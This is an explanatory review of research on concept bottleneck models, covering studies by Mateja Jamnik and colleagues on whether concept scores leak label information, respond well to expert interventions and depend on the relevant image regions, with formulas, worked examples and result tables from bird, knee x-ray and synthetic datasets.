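# Do concept bottleneck models learn as intended? Studies by Mateja Jamnik and co-authors

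## Concept bottleneck models as proposed in 2020

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts properties people can name, called concepts, and then predicts its answer only from those concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, it predicts concepts such as "red wing" or "grey tail" and uses them to predict the species. An ordinary neural network goes from pixels to species through layers of numbers that have no agreed meaning. In a CBM, each number in one of the layers stands for a named concept, so a person can read that layer and correct it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form. Systems for recognising faces and animals had used the same idea around 2009, before end-to-end networks overtook them on accuracy.

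Concept names help only if they are accurate. A score labelled "red wing" could instead follow the bird's species, or the kind of forest in which the species lives, and on most test photographs nobody would notice the difference. Between 2021 and 2025 Mateja Jamnik, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, co-authored three studies of whether concept predictions mean what their names say. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021, ICLR workshop on responsible AI) reported that concept scores can carry information beyond their concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025) found that many concept predictions shift when irrelevant parts of the input change. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships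 in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024, ICML conference) found that models often miss known relationships between concepts, for instance that birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails.

In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 CBM papers, two of them from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the papers deal only with images.

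### From x-ray to grade

Koh and colleagues open with the example of a radiologist who grades arthritis in a knee. In a concept bottleneck model for this task, the concept predictor g turns the x-ray x into a list of scores g(x), with one number for each concept, such as how far the joint space has narrowed or how large the bone spurs are. The label predictor f then turns that list into a grade, so the model's answer is f(g(x)). Because f does not receive the x-ray, all its information about the knee comes from the scores.

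Building such a model takes little extra engineering. The developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty when a unit's output differs from its concept label. The main extra work is labelling the concepts in every training image. Images the model processes after training don't need these labels.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns to match the true concepts c, and f learns separately to predict the label y from those same true concepts. The two meet only at test time, when f has to make do with g's predictions. Sequential training produces the same g but then trains f on g's predictions, mistakes included, so that f can adapt to them. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise a single sum over the training examples i and the concepts j:

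$$\sum_i \Big( L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big)$$

Here L_Y measures the error in the label, L_C measures the error in one concept, and the weight λ sets how much concept errors count. Under independent and sequential training, g's loss depends only on how accurately it predicts the concepts. Under joint training, a change in the scores that improves the label prediction can also lower the loss, even if the change has nothing to do with the concept, provided that the reduction in label error exceeds λ times the increase in concept error. With λ near zero, the result is an ordinary network with one layer whose units are named after concepts but barely trained to match them. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for birds, the values that gave the best label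 accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high.

Six years later, no training method has become standard. According to Knab and colleagues, joint and sequential training are both widely used. Joint training tunes the parts to each other but makes leakage more likely, meaning that the scores carry information beyond the concepts they name. Sequential training can reduce leakage, but users who want to correct a score may not know what values g normally produces. Independent training does best at limiting leakage and letting users correct scores, but it may require concept labels for training both parts, which many projects lack.

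### Three promises and an intervention

Margeloiu and colleagues summarise the case for CBMs as three promises, which they attribute to Koh and colleagues. Interpretability is "being able to note which concepts are important for the targets", where targets are the labels. Predictability is "being able to predict the targets from the concepts alone". Intervenability is being able to "replace predicted concept values with ground truth values" and get better predictions as a result. All three depend on each score measuring the concept it is named after, though the definitions don't mention this. If the score for bone spurs also encodes the overall severity of the disease, a radiologist who learns that this score drives the grade has learned little about bone spurs, and the grade no longer comes from the concepts alone.

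To illustrate an intervention, suppose a model has two concepts, and f predicts a grade from 0 to 3 by adding the narrowing score to 0.6 times the spur score. For one x-ray, g gives narrowing 1.1 and spurs 2.0, so f predicts 1.1 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 2.3. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an image artefact and sets its score to 0. The prediction drops to 1.1, close to the true grade of 1, without any retraining.

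Similar arithmetic shows how a correct intervention can make a prediction worse. Suppose that joint training with a small λ has led g to score a grade-2 spur as 6, and f to multiply that score by 0.2. The spur still contributes 1.2, and the predicted grade is right. A radiologist who sees a 6 on a scale that stops at 3 will replace it with the true value, 2. The contribution then falls to 0.4, and the predicted grade is too low.

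### Knees and birds

Most of the early evidence comes from two datasets. One, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), contains 36,369 x-rays from 4,172 patients, and each x-ray shows one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard measure of severity, which Koh and colleagues reduced to four levels. The ten concepts take ordered grades rather than yes or no. Four describe bone spurs at different places in the joint, four describe hardened bone and two describe narrowing. Radiologists graded the concepts separately for each knee, so two knees with the same overall grade can differ in their concepts. The Initiative assessed most of these concepts only in patients who had reached a certain overall grade in at least one knee. For everyone else Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, entered zeros, so some of the concept labels rest on an assumption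 about healthy knees.

The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. It comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes per photograph, each marked by a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. The marks are noisy because one worker may call a belly red where another would call it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned them up by majority vote within each species. If a species has 60 photographs and workers marked "black wing" in 35 of them, all 60 count as showing a black wing, even one where a branch hides the wing. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species have, which left 112 concepts.

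The resulting labels are class-level, so every image of a species has the same ones. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that this is an approximation, since plumage varies with sex and age and some parts are out of view. Because the species determines all 112 concept labels on CUB, a predictor that recognised the species from any cue could get every concept right without using the wing to predict "black wing". Koh and colleagues acknowledged more generally, in a footnote, that a model that learns spurious correlations can still achieve high concept accuracy if the validation data share them.

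### What Koh and colleagues found

The table gives their average errors on held-out images. For knee grades, this is the root mean square error, roughly the size of a typical miss. The last row shows an ordinary network trained without concepts, from which they later tried to read out the concepts with a simple linear model.

| Training | Knee grade error | Wrong species | Knee concept error (in standard deviations) | Wrong bird concepts |
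|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on knee X-rays. On bird photographs, it lowered accuracy by about two and a half percentage points under joint training and by more than six under the other methods. A concept error of 3.4% on birds amounts to nearly four mistakes per photograph, because each has 112 concepts. Roughly nine in ten concept labels are "absent", so a predictor that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that even a single wrong concept raises the species error by 25%.

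Koh and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether CBMs predict concepts from the bird or from the background. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the CBMs misidentified between 48% and 50%. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share a concept, so in training it appears against many backgrounds and its link to any one of them weakens. Some of that link remains, since the concept error was about 7%, twice the figure on the original photographs.

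Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by an expert who always supplies the true value. On knees, correcting just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With no corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the others, but with all ten concepts replaced it was the best. This fits the way it was trained, because its f learned from true concepts, which are what an intervention supplies. In the sequential and joint models, f learned from predicted scores, so an intervention gives it a different kind of value from those it was trained on. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model for knees with λ cut to 0.01. Replacing that model's predictions with the true values slightly increased the error, the same effect as in the example of the spur scored as 6.

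In the bird task, f in the sequential and joint models reads raw scores that can take any value, so there is no obvious number to enter for "yes". Koh and colleagues entered the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". They also corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour was used to set all the wing colour concepts. Interventions helped the independent model most and didn't help the joint model at all. When Koh and colleagues rebuilt the joint model so that f read probabilities between 0 and 1, interventions did help, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

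Margeloiu and colleagues later reproduced the plot of these results. They wrote in their main text that interventions work less well on joint and sequential models than on independent ones, but wrote the reverse in the caption. Koh and colleagues' results support the main text, and the caption is probably a slip. For the joint model, the caption would be correct only at the left edge of the curves, before the expert has corrected anything. Shin and colleagues have since confirmed that interventions are generally most effective after independent training.

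The number of corrections an expert has to make also depends on their order. Koh and colleagues corrected the bird concepts in random order. Shin and colleagues found that halving the species error takes 43 corrected concepts in random order, but 12 when the expert starts with the concepts whose predictions are least certain. Newer designs also let one correction update related concepts. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), five interventions on CUB bring species accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 87.5% and 76.8% for two earlier variants. Interventions have thus become much better at raising accuracy, but higher accuracy after a correction does not establish what the concept score meant before it.

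### Concept embedding models

Jamnik has also helped to build models of the kind these studies criticise. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), with Jamnik as last author, replaced the single number per concept with a vector, a list of numbers. For each concept in each image, a concept embedding model (CEM) computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent". It then adds p times the first to (1 − p) times the second, where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. If p is 0.1 but an expert knows that the concept is present, the expert sets p to 1 and f receives only the "present" vector. To prepare the model for such corrections, the true value replaces p at random a quarter of the time during training.

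The extra capacity lets more information through, which helps most when the labelled concepts are not enough to determine the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported accuracy that matched or beat ordinary networks, and larger gains from interventions than with standard CBMs. However, their main comparison was with jointly trained CBMs, the kind for which Koh and colleagues had seen interventions fail on birds. They also tried wrong interventions and found that a CEM withstands a few of them without losing much accuracy. They suggest this is because even the vector for the wrong answer still carries information about the label, a form of leakage that helped the model in this test.

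## The 2021 study: do concept scores carry only their concepts?

### One concept at a time

A radiologist who knew only one of the ten knee concepts, such as the size of a single bone spur, could not grade arthritis well, and a CBM with only one concept should do no better. Margeloiu and colleagues tested this on the OAI x-rays by training a separate model for each concept with each of the three training methods. They compared these models with a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives the concept's true value. The oracle's error indicates how well the concept alone predicts the grade. If a CBM has clearly lower error than the oracle, its score must contain information besides the concept, because the score is f's only input.

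| Model | Knee grade error with one concept | Knee grade error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models beat the oracle on every concept, in one case with an error of 0.44 against the oracle's 0.80. Their errors came close to the 0.441 that Koh and colleagues measured for an ordinary network without concepts, so the concept layer hardly acted as a bottleneck.

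A small example shows how one number can do this. Suppose a concept is either present or absent, scores above 0.5 count as "present", and grades run from 0 to 3. When the concept is absent, g outputs 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the grade. When it is present, g outputs 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%, yet f can recover the exact grade. Joint training rewards this arrangement. If the four grades are equally common and unrelated to the concept, the average squared error in the grade falls from 1.25 to 0, while that in the concept rises from 0 to only 0.035. The total loss falls for any λ below about 36, and the OAI models used λ = 1.

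Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found similar patterns in trained models. Their toy task had two yes-or-no concepts, and the label was "yes" if at least one was present. In a joint model with λ = 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the label, although concept accuracy was essentially the same as in a model without leakage. With λ = 0.01, the scores followed the label more closely than they followed their own concept. The usual definition of this kind of leakage compares the score Ĉ with the true concept C:

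$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here, I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and Y is the label. A score can also leak information about other concepts, which Parisini and colleagues consider the lesser problem.

Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training, since the other two methods don't train g on the label. The sequential models beat the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, though they described the two as similar. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, soon showed that leakage doesn't need joint training. They trained a sequential model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. The true concept values were always "no", so a predictor using them could only guess,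 but the model was right 69% of the time. A predicted probability of "4" depends on how far a digit lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, so it carries information about the digit's shape even when the digit isn't a 4.

### Limits of the one-concept test

A single concept is an extreme case because it leaves much of the grade unexplained, so leakage can greatly reduce the joint model's error. With all ten concepts, the oracle's error is 0.16 and the joint model's is 0.42, so the comparison can no longer reveal leakage even if there is some. The 0.16 may slightly overstate how well the concepts predict the grade, since the zeros filled in for unassessed patients themselves indicate a low grade. The test shows that a score can hold a lot of information about the label, but not how much it holds in a model with a full set of concepts.

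The results also depend heavily on the weight λ, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledged. They kept the values that Koh and colleagues had chosen. For the one-concept models, they reported grade errors but not concept errors, so readers can't tell whether the scores still matched their concepts, as in the example above.

In a second test, on the CUB birds, Margeloiu and colleagues compared which concepts each model relied on. They used Integrated Gradients, which gradually changes a neutral input into the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. They then used R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well each model's importance values agreed with the oracle's. R² was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model. Between the sequential and joint models, it was only 0.07.

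They concluded that the models use concepts as proxies for information about the label. That is plausible for the joint model, but agreement can also be low because the 112 bird concepts overlap heavily, so quite different weightings can identify the same species. Two oracles trained from different random starts might also disagree, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

Their case on interventions is even weaker. It consists of Koh and colleagues' curves, printed with the caption that contradicts the text, and a suggestion that the problem comes from splitting a property such as wing colour into separate yes-or-no concepts.

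### Where on the bird does the score come from?

The study's other claim is about which pixels of the input image affect a concept score. Margeloiu and colleagues examined this with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on a model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages these maps over several noisy copies of the image. They used both methods, along with Integrated Gradients.

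For "wing pattern", they averaged three maps, one each for solid, spotted and striped wings, and the result covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the three methods picked out the leg. Maps for "bill shape" had the same problem. All the images came from the training set, and the models had predicted the concepts in them correctly, so high concept accuracy would not have revealed these problems.

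This evidence is suggestive but limited. The paper shows only a few photographs and three kinds of concept, and it doesn't count how often the maps miss the relevant part. Yet Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that "none of the concepts" correspond to anything meaningful in the image. They also suspected that existing saliency methods may be "ill-equipped" for CBMs. A blurry map can come from the method as well as from the model, so later studies, including two of Jamnik's, changed parts of the input and checked whether the concept scores changed.

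Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only method that fulfills all three promises of CBMs, but the independent model's maps were no better than the joint model's. This does not contradict their suggestion, because none of the three promises concerns where in the image a score comes from. Still, a user who reads "striped wing" will assume that the model examined the wing.

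The two claims also rest on different data, since the one-concept test used knee images and the published maps all show birds. The birds' class-level labels could explain those maps however f and g were trained.

### The 2026 audit of the bird data

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) examined those labels and the models trained on them. A model that recognises the species can predict all of that species' class-level labels without detecting any of the concepts.

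The audit suggests that real models do something like this. The class-level labels agree with the original marks for each photograph on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A model that matched the original marks perfectly would therefore score about 82% against the class-level labels, but the CBM and CEM in the audit scored about 95%. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, which a good model could correct. But counting only the marks that annotators were certain about raised agreement only to 84%.

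Saralajew and colleagues next trained several classifiers to name the species from the true per-image concepts alone, and the best was right 37.5% of the time. The CBM and CEM reached 73% and 77% with class-level labels, and 58% and 68% with per-image labels. The 37.5% isn't a ceiling, because the annotations are noisy and a photograph shows degrees of evidence that a yes-or-no label leaves out, but both models exceed it by more than 20 percentage points.

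To find the source of the extra accuracy, they built a model that computes each concept score from a small square patch of the image. They trained it on concepts only, froze it, then fitted a linear classifier to measure how much information the scores contained about the species. The table compares the results under class-level labels with those of a network that uses most or all of the image.

| Image area behind each feature | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
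|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 43% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Joint | 70.6% | 55% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 16% |

The two rows for 33-pixel patches support the 2021 criticism of joint training, which raised species accuracy by 12 points but lowered concept accuracy by 20. The first row is evidence against the 2021 remedy of separate training, because that model never trained on species, yet its scores identify them almost twice as well as the true per-image concepts do. Separate training removes one cause of leakage, but with class-level labels, recognising the species still helps a model predict the concepts. Rounding the scores to yes or no, a common remedy for leakage, doesn't help here either, since 112 yes-or-no answers can still identify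 a species. Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the network may alter more than the patch size, so the differences between rows are not exact causal effects.

The patch model also allows a cleaner saliency test, because each score comes from one known patch and nobody has to estimate which pixels mattered. Saralajew and colleagues counted how often that patch lay close to the right body part, within about 34 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. With class-level labels, it did so for 80% of head concepts, 21% of wing concepts, 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The model was mostly predicting wing and belly concepts from the head, the part that best identifies the species. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% for the head, 39% for wings, 46% for the body and 8% for the tail. Better labels thus corrected part of the problem, though results for tails and legs remained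 poor. These findings agree with what Margeloiu and colleagues saw in their maps, and suggest that the labels are a major cause.

The audit also found that a classifier given only the CEM's concept scores reached 70% species accuracy, compared with 77% for the CEM itself, whose f takes vectors as input. With per-image labels, the figures were 52% and 68%. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the CEM changed its predicted species in 19% of cases. The concept score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a user watching the scores would have had little idea why the prediction changed.

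### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss trains each score to predict its concept but does not prevent it from carrying other information. In principle, a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss, so the loss does not make the concept layer a bottleneck.

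Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds the missing constraint. During training, a third penalty pulls each score towards a value fixed by the concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept it is, up to a constant factor,

$$\gamma \sum_j \big(g_j(x) - t_j\big)^2, \qquad t_j = \begin{cases} +3 & \text{if concept } j \text{ is present} \\ -3 & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

The weight γ sets how strict the bottleneck is. In the knee example, such a penalty would push 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 into one value, and the random noise the method adds to scores would blur any remaining differences. With the targets, an expert who intervenes to mark a concept as "present" now also knows which number to enter.

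To test the idea, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known properties of the images from the concept set and measured how much the scores revealed about them. In MPI3D, a dataset whose images vary in a few known factors such as an object's position, an ordinary CBM's scores removed 28% of the uncertainty about the withheld properties. The strictest minimal CBM's scores removed none. The benefit was much smaller on real photographs, with the figure for CUB falling from 3.8% to 2.4%, each with a margin of error of about one point.

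Under the constraint, concept accuracy on CUB fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%, but species accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. On MPI3D, where the remaining concepts are of little use for predicting the label, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Almudévar and colleagues do not consider these losses a failure, because the lost accuracy came from information that the concepts never contained.

The remedy limits what information a score can carry beyond its training label, but not which part of the image the score is based on. This matters for the bird results because the labels are assigned by species, so a model can meet the targets perfectly by recognising the species and looking up its labels. A "black wing" score could be exactly +3 even if the model based it on the bird's head.

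### The case for some leakage

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on CEMs and co-authored the two later studies covered here, thinks the field has drawn the wrong lesson. His June 2026 paper, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), starts from the fact that concept sets are usually incomplete, meaning they leave out information needed to predict the label. A model restricted to such a set will be inaccurate, and few people will use it. He argues that developers should let the missing information through and control where it goes.

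He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They divide a concept's representation into the part that an intervention overwrites and a remainder R. Sufficiency requires that the remainders hold whatever the input x reveals about the label beyond the concepts:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

Localisation requires the information a concept carries about the label to stay in the part that the expert overwrites. To encourage both, he adds a loss that measures the label error after every concept is replaced with its true value. Independent training is the limiting case, in which f learns only from this loss.

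His main experiment used CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independent CBM identified 48% of the birds. A hybrid CBM, which had 500 extra units without labels beside the 22 concept scores, reached 73% when trained with the new loss. It predicted the concepts about as well as the independent CBM, and its accuracy improved more under interventions. He also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models with different random starts (4.5). The 2021 comparison of importance values lacked such a baseline. Without the new loss, the hybrid and the independent model shared 2.0.

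These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that it sometimes does, because several leaky models gained nothing from corrections on the 22-concept task until he added his loss. His argument about interpretability is weaker. The hybrid model keeps its extra information mostly in separate, unnamed units, whereas Margeloiu and colleagues had found it inside a score named after a concept. And although the five largest weights match, the hybrid's 25-point advantage must come from information that the 22 concepts do not express. He replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict CBM is far less accurate without offering a fuller explanation.

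The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. Espinosa Zarlenga relies on concept accuracy, weights and the response to interventions, and considers the charge of lost interpretability unfalsifiable until critics define interpretability. Parisini and colleagues had argued that a poor response to interventions proves leakage but a good response doesn't rule it out, and that for CEMs the test gives no evidence about interpretability. They worry about cases such as cancer diagnosis, where a score for a tumour's grade might also reflect its stage, which doctors assess separately. A model could mix up the two and still respond well to interventions. Saralajew and colleagues take a middle position, accepting that some leakage may be harmless but wanting developers to identify the source of extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts.

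Espinosa Zarlenga has since narrowed his own claim, with Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (October 2026) proves that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. This can happen because both conditions describe the information in the representation, while the harm depends on how f responds to corrected scores combined with unchanged remainders, a combination that may be new to f.

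They also tested what happens when an expert corrects concepts one at a time, as people would in practice. On CUB, with 50 concepts and his loss, correcting all the concepts lowered the average label error. But in 91% of the sampled orders of correction, the error at some point rose above its level with no corrections, so an expert who stopped there would have left the model slightly worse than before. Adding a penalty on any correction that raises the error reduced this share to 51%, while species accuracy stayed at about 78%. The increases were small, and the new penalty cut the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

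## Locality, 2023 to 2025: do concept predictions use the relevant part of the input?

The workshop paper *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2023) relies on tests that change part of an image and measure the effect on concept scores. These tests are more direct than the saliency maps of 2021. If the score for "grey tail" moves when only the background changes, the background affects that score. The paper distinguishes two kinds of locality. Spatial locality means that a concept's score depends only on the pixels that show the concept. Semantic locality means that the score doesn't depend on unrelated concepts, so a green background should not make "green feathers" more likely.

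### Twenty combinations out of 288

To test semantic locality, Raman and colleagues used dSprites, a set of simple images that each show one shape. They divided the shape's position, size, rotation and other properties into 18 yes-or-no concepts, which can occur in 288 combinations. They trained CBMs on 20 of these combinations and tested them on all 288.

The models made no errors on the training images. On the test images, they tended to output one of the 20 combinations from training, or something close to it, even when the image showed a different one. They got 64% of the concepts right, the same as the average for picking one of the 288 combinations at random. Label accuracy was 3%, and independent training raised it only to 8%, so leakage from the label was not the main cause.

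This test is severe because properties that are unrelated in the full set will be correlated by chance in a sample of 20 combinations, and the labels don't indicate which of two correlated properties a concept refers to. Increasing the number of training combinations from 5 to 20 raised concept accuracy by only six points, but 20 is still only 7% of the total.

The 2025 journal version, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, drops this experiment and defines locality only in terms of input features. Raman and colleagues added two metrics, tests on photographs of everyday scenes and newer CBM variants, and a theorem on how correlated concepts let a model predict one concept from others.

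### Three ways to change an image

The local region of concept j in image x, written L_j(x), is a smallest set of input features that is enough to determine the concept. For "grey tail", it would be pixels of the tail. For "blurry photograph", it may be the whole image, in which case the model automatically satisfies locality because nothing lies outside the region.

Each metric changes the image differently. Locality leakage is the most drastic. For each of the k concepts, it keeps the local region fixed, lets everything else change, and records the largest movement in the score that any such change can produce:

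$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'\,:\,x'=x \text{ on } L_j(x)} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|$$

Suppose an image has a square on the left and a triangle on the right, and the two concepts are "left square" and "right square". The model gives them scores of 0.95 and 0.10. An attacker can lower the "left square" score to 0.15 by altering only the right half, a change of 0.80, and raise the "right square" score to 0.70 by altering only the left half, a change of 0.60. Locality leakage for this image is the average of the two changes, 0.70. It would be 0 for a model that used only the relevant half of the image for each concept.

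Locality intervention uses only real images. It compares x with every other image z in the dataset that has the same true value for concept j, and takes the largest difference in score:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{z\,:\,c_j(z)=c_j(x)} \big|g_j(z) - g_j(x)\big|$$

Locality masking covers one part of the image with a plain patch. Let M_j(x) be the image with concept j's region covered, and let S_j be the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with it. The metric has two halves:

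$$\text{relevant} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|g_j(M_j(x)) - g_j(x)\big|$$

$$\text{irrelevant} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{j'\in S_j}\big|g_j(M_{j'}(x)) - g_j(x)\big|$$

A model that satisfies locality should have a high relevant value and a low irrelevant value. For example, covering the tail should change the tail score, but covering the beak should not.

### Why locality is a separate question

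Locality leakage is about which pixels can change a concept's score, so despite its name it does not measure leakage, which is about the information the score carries. For example, a "grey tail" score computed from the tail alone could still encode the species if the tail's shape reveals it.

To support the distinction, Raman and colleagues computed the oracle impurity score for networks of different depths. This existing metric measures how much information a concept score contains about other concepts beyond what the true labels contain. It stayed between 0.05 and 0.10, close to its ideal of 0, while locality leakage varied widely. Locality leakage also stayed near 1 in the deeper networks after they added a direct connection from the input to the label, a known remedy for leakage.

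Spurious correlations are more closely related to locality. These are patterns that hold in the training data but may fail elsewhere, and researchers usually worry about them because accuracy then drops. Locality concerns the explanation, which can be wrong even when the correlation is reliable. If birds with grey wings almost always have grey tails, a model can accurately predict the tail colour from the wing, but a user who reads "grey tail" will wrongly assume that the model examined the tail.

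Using correlated features could be an advantage, since the wing is the best evidence available when a branch hides the tail. Raman and colleagues reply that a score based on such features no longer explains anything about its concept, and becomes less robust when those features change. They accept that CUB may encourage such guesses, because some of its photographs are labelled for parts they don't show.

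### Triangles and squares

For their controlled experiments, they drew images with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding either a triangle or a square. Each position has two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle". The shapes are independent, so the shape at one position doesn't help a model predict the shape at another.

They trained convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small filters. The networks had three to seven layers, and all reached perfect concept and label accuracy. They then used gradients to search for the most damaging change outside each local region. Locality leakage was at least 0.4 for every network and dataset, and above 0.9 for seven-layer networks on every dataset. Label information cannot explain this, because independent training still produced a locality leakage of 1 in the workshop version of the experiment, where Raman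 and colleagues gave every image the same label.

Deeper networks usually have more parameters and a larger receptive field, the area of the image that can affect one unit. Raman and colleagues held each of these constant in turn, and the seven-layer networks still reached a locality leakage of 1.0, so they concluded that depth itself was mainly responsible. But fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, did not show the same pattern. With 15 units per layer, their leakage was 0.97 for one layer, 0.57 for two and 0.74 for three, and results for some sizes varied greatly between runs. The advice to prefer smaller models is therefore based mostly on one type of network and on toy images.

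High locality leakage alongside perfect accuracy is less surprising given that the networks saw only triangles and squares in training, so nothing constrained their scores for other patterns. The metric also allows any pixel values, including ones no camera would record. Raman and colleagues therefore tried a version of the search that penalises large changes. Leakage fell as the penalty grew, but they could still find slightly altered images on which it was close to 1. This matters where someone might tamper with the input, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary use, where such changes may never occur.

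Changes to training helped little. Networks trained for 30 or more passes through the data had perfect concept accuracy and locality leakage of at least 0.9, and stopping earlier lowered both. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced locality leakage to 0.5 but also reduced accuracy. With adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, locality leakage stayed between 0.6 and 0.9, and it got worse in shallow networks. Removing the smallest weights from trained networks and retraining them for one pass looked more promising. In the workshop paper, Raman and colleagues had found that this gave low locality leakage with high accuracy, though again only on synthetic shapes.

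### Birds and everyday scenes

For real images, Raman and colleagues used CUB and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes whose concepts are ten kinds of object, such as bowls and spoons. They first trained models on 25% to 100% of the concept combinations. Locality intervention fell as this share rose. With half the combinations, it was 0.06 on the eight-position synthetic images and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. They recommend large datasets with varied combinations of concepts.

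The advice is sensible, but the experiment only partly supports it. Removing combinations also removes their images, so the models trained on fewer combinations also had less data. On CUB with class-level labels, removing combinations removes entire species.

Locality intervention also has a more basic problem on photographs. It mostly measures how consistent the concept scores are, whichever part of the image they depend on. In the synthetic images, two squares in the same position look alike, so comparing two images holds the local region fixed. Two birds with black wings differ in pose, lighting and the wings themselves, so a score that depended only on the wing could still differ between them. A model that recognised the species and output that species' class-level labels would get a perfect 0, because it would give the same score to every image with the same label.

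Masking tests more directly whether concept predictions use the relevant part of the image. On CUB, Raman and colleagues blacked out a circle around the marked centre of each body part, except for pixels closer to another part. On COCO, they blacked out the object's bounding box. The table gives the average change in the concept scores. Besides the standard CBM and the CEM, it includes the probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM), which represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors, and the label-free CBM, which gets its concepts from a language model instead of human labels.

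| Dataset | Model | Label accuracy | Relevant part covered | Irrelevant part covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | CBM, seven layers | 100% | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic | CEM | 100% | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Synthetic | ProbCBM | 100% | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | CBM, seven layers | 67.1% | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 74.6% | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 68.1% | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 68.2% | 0.008 | 0.007 |
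| COCO | CBM, seven layers | 83.9% | 0.144 | 0.095 |
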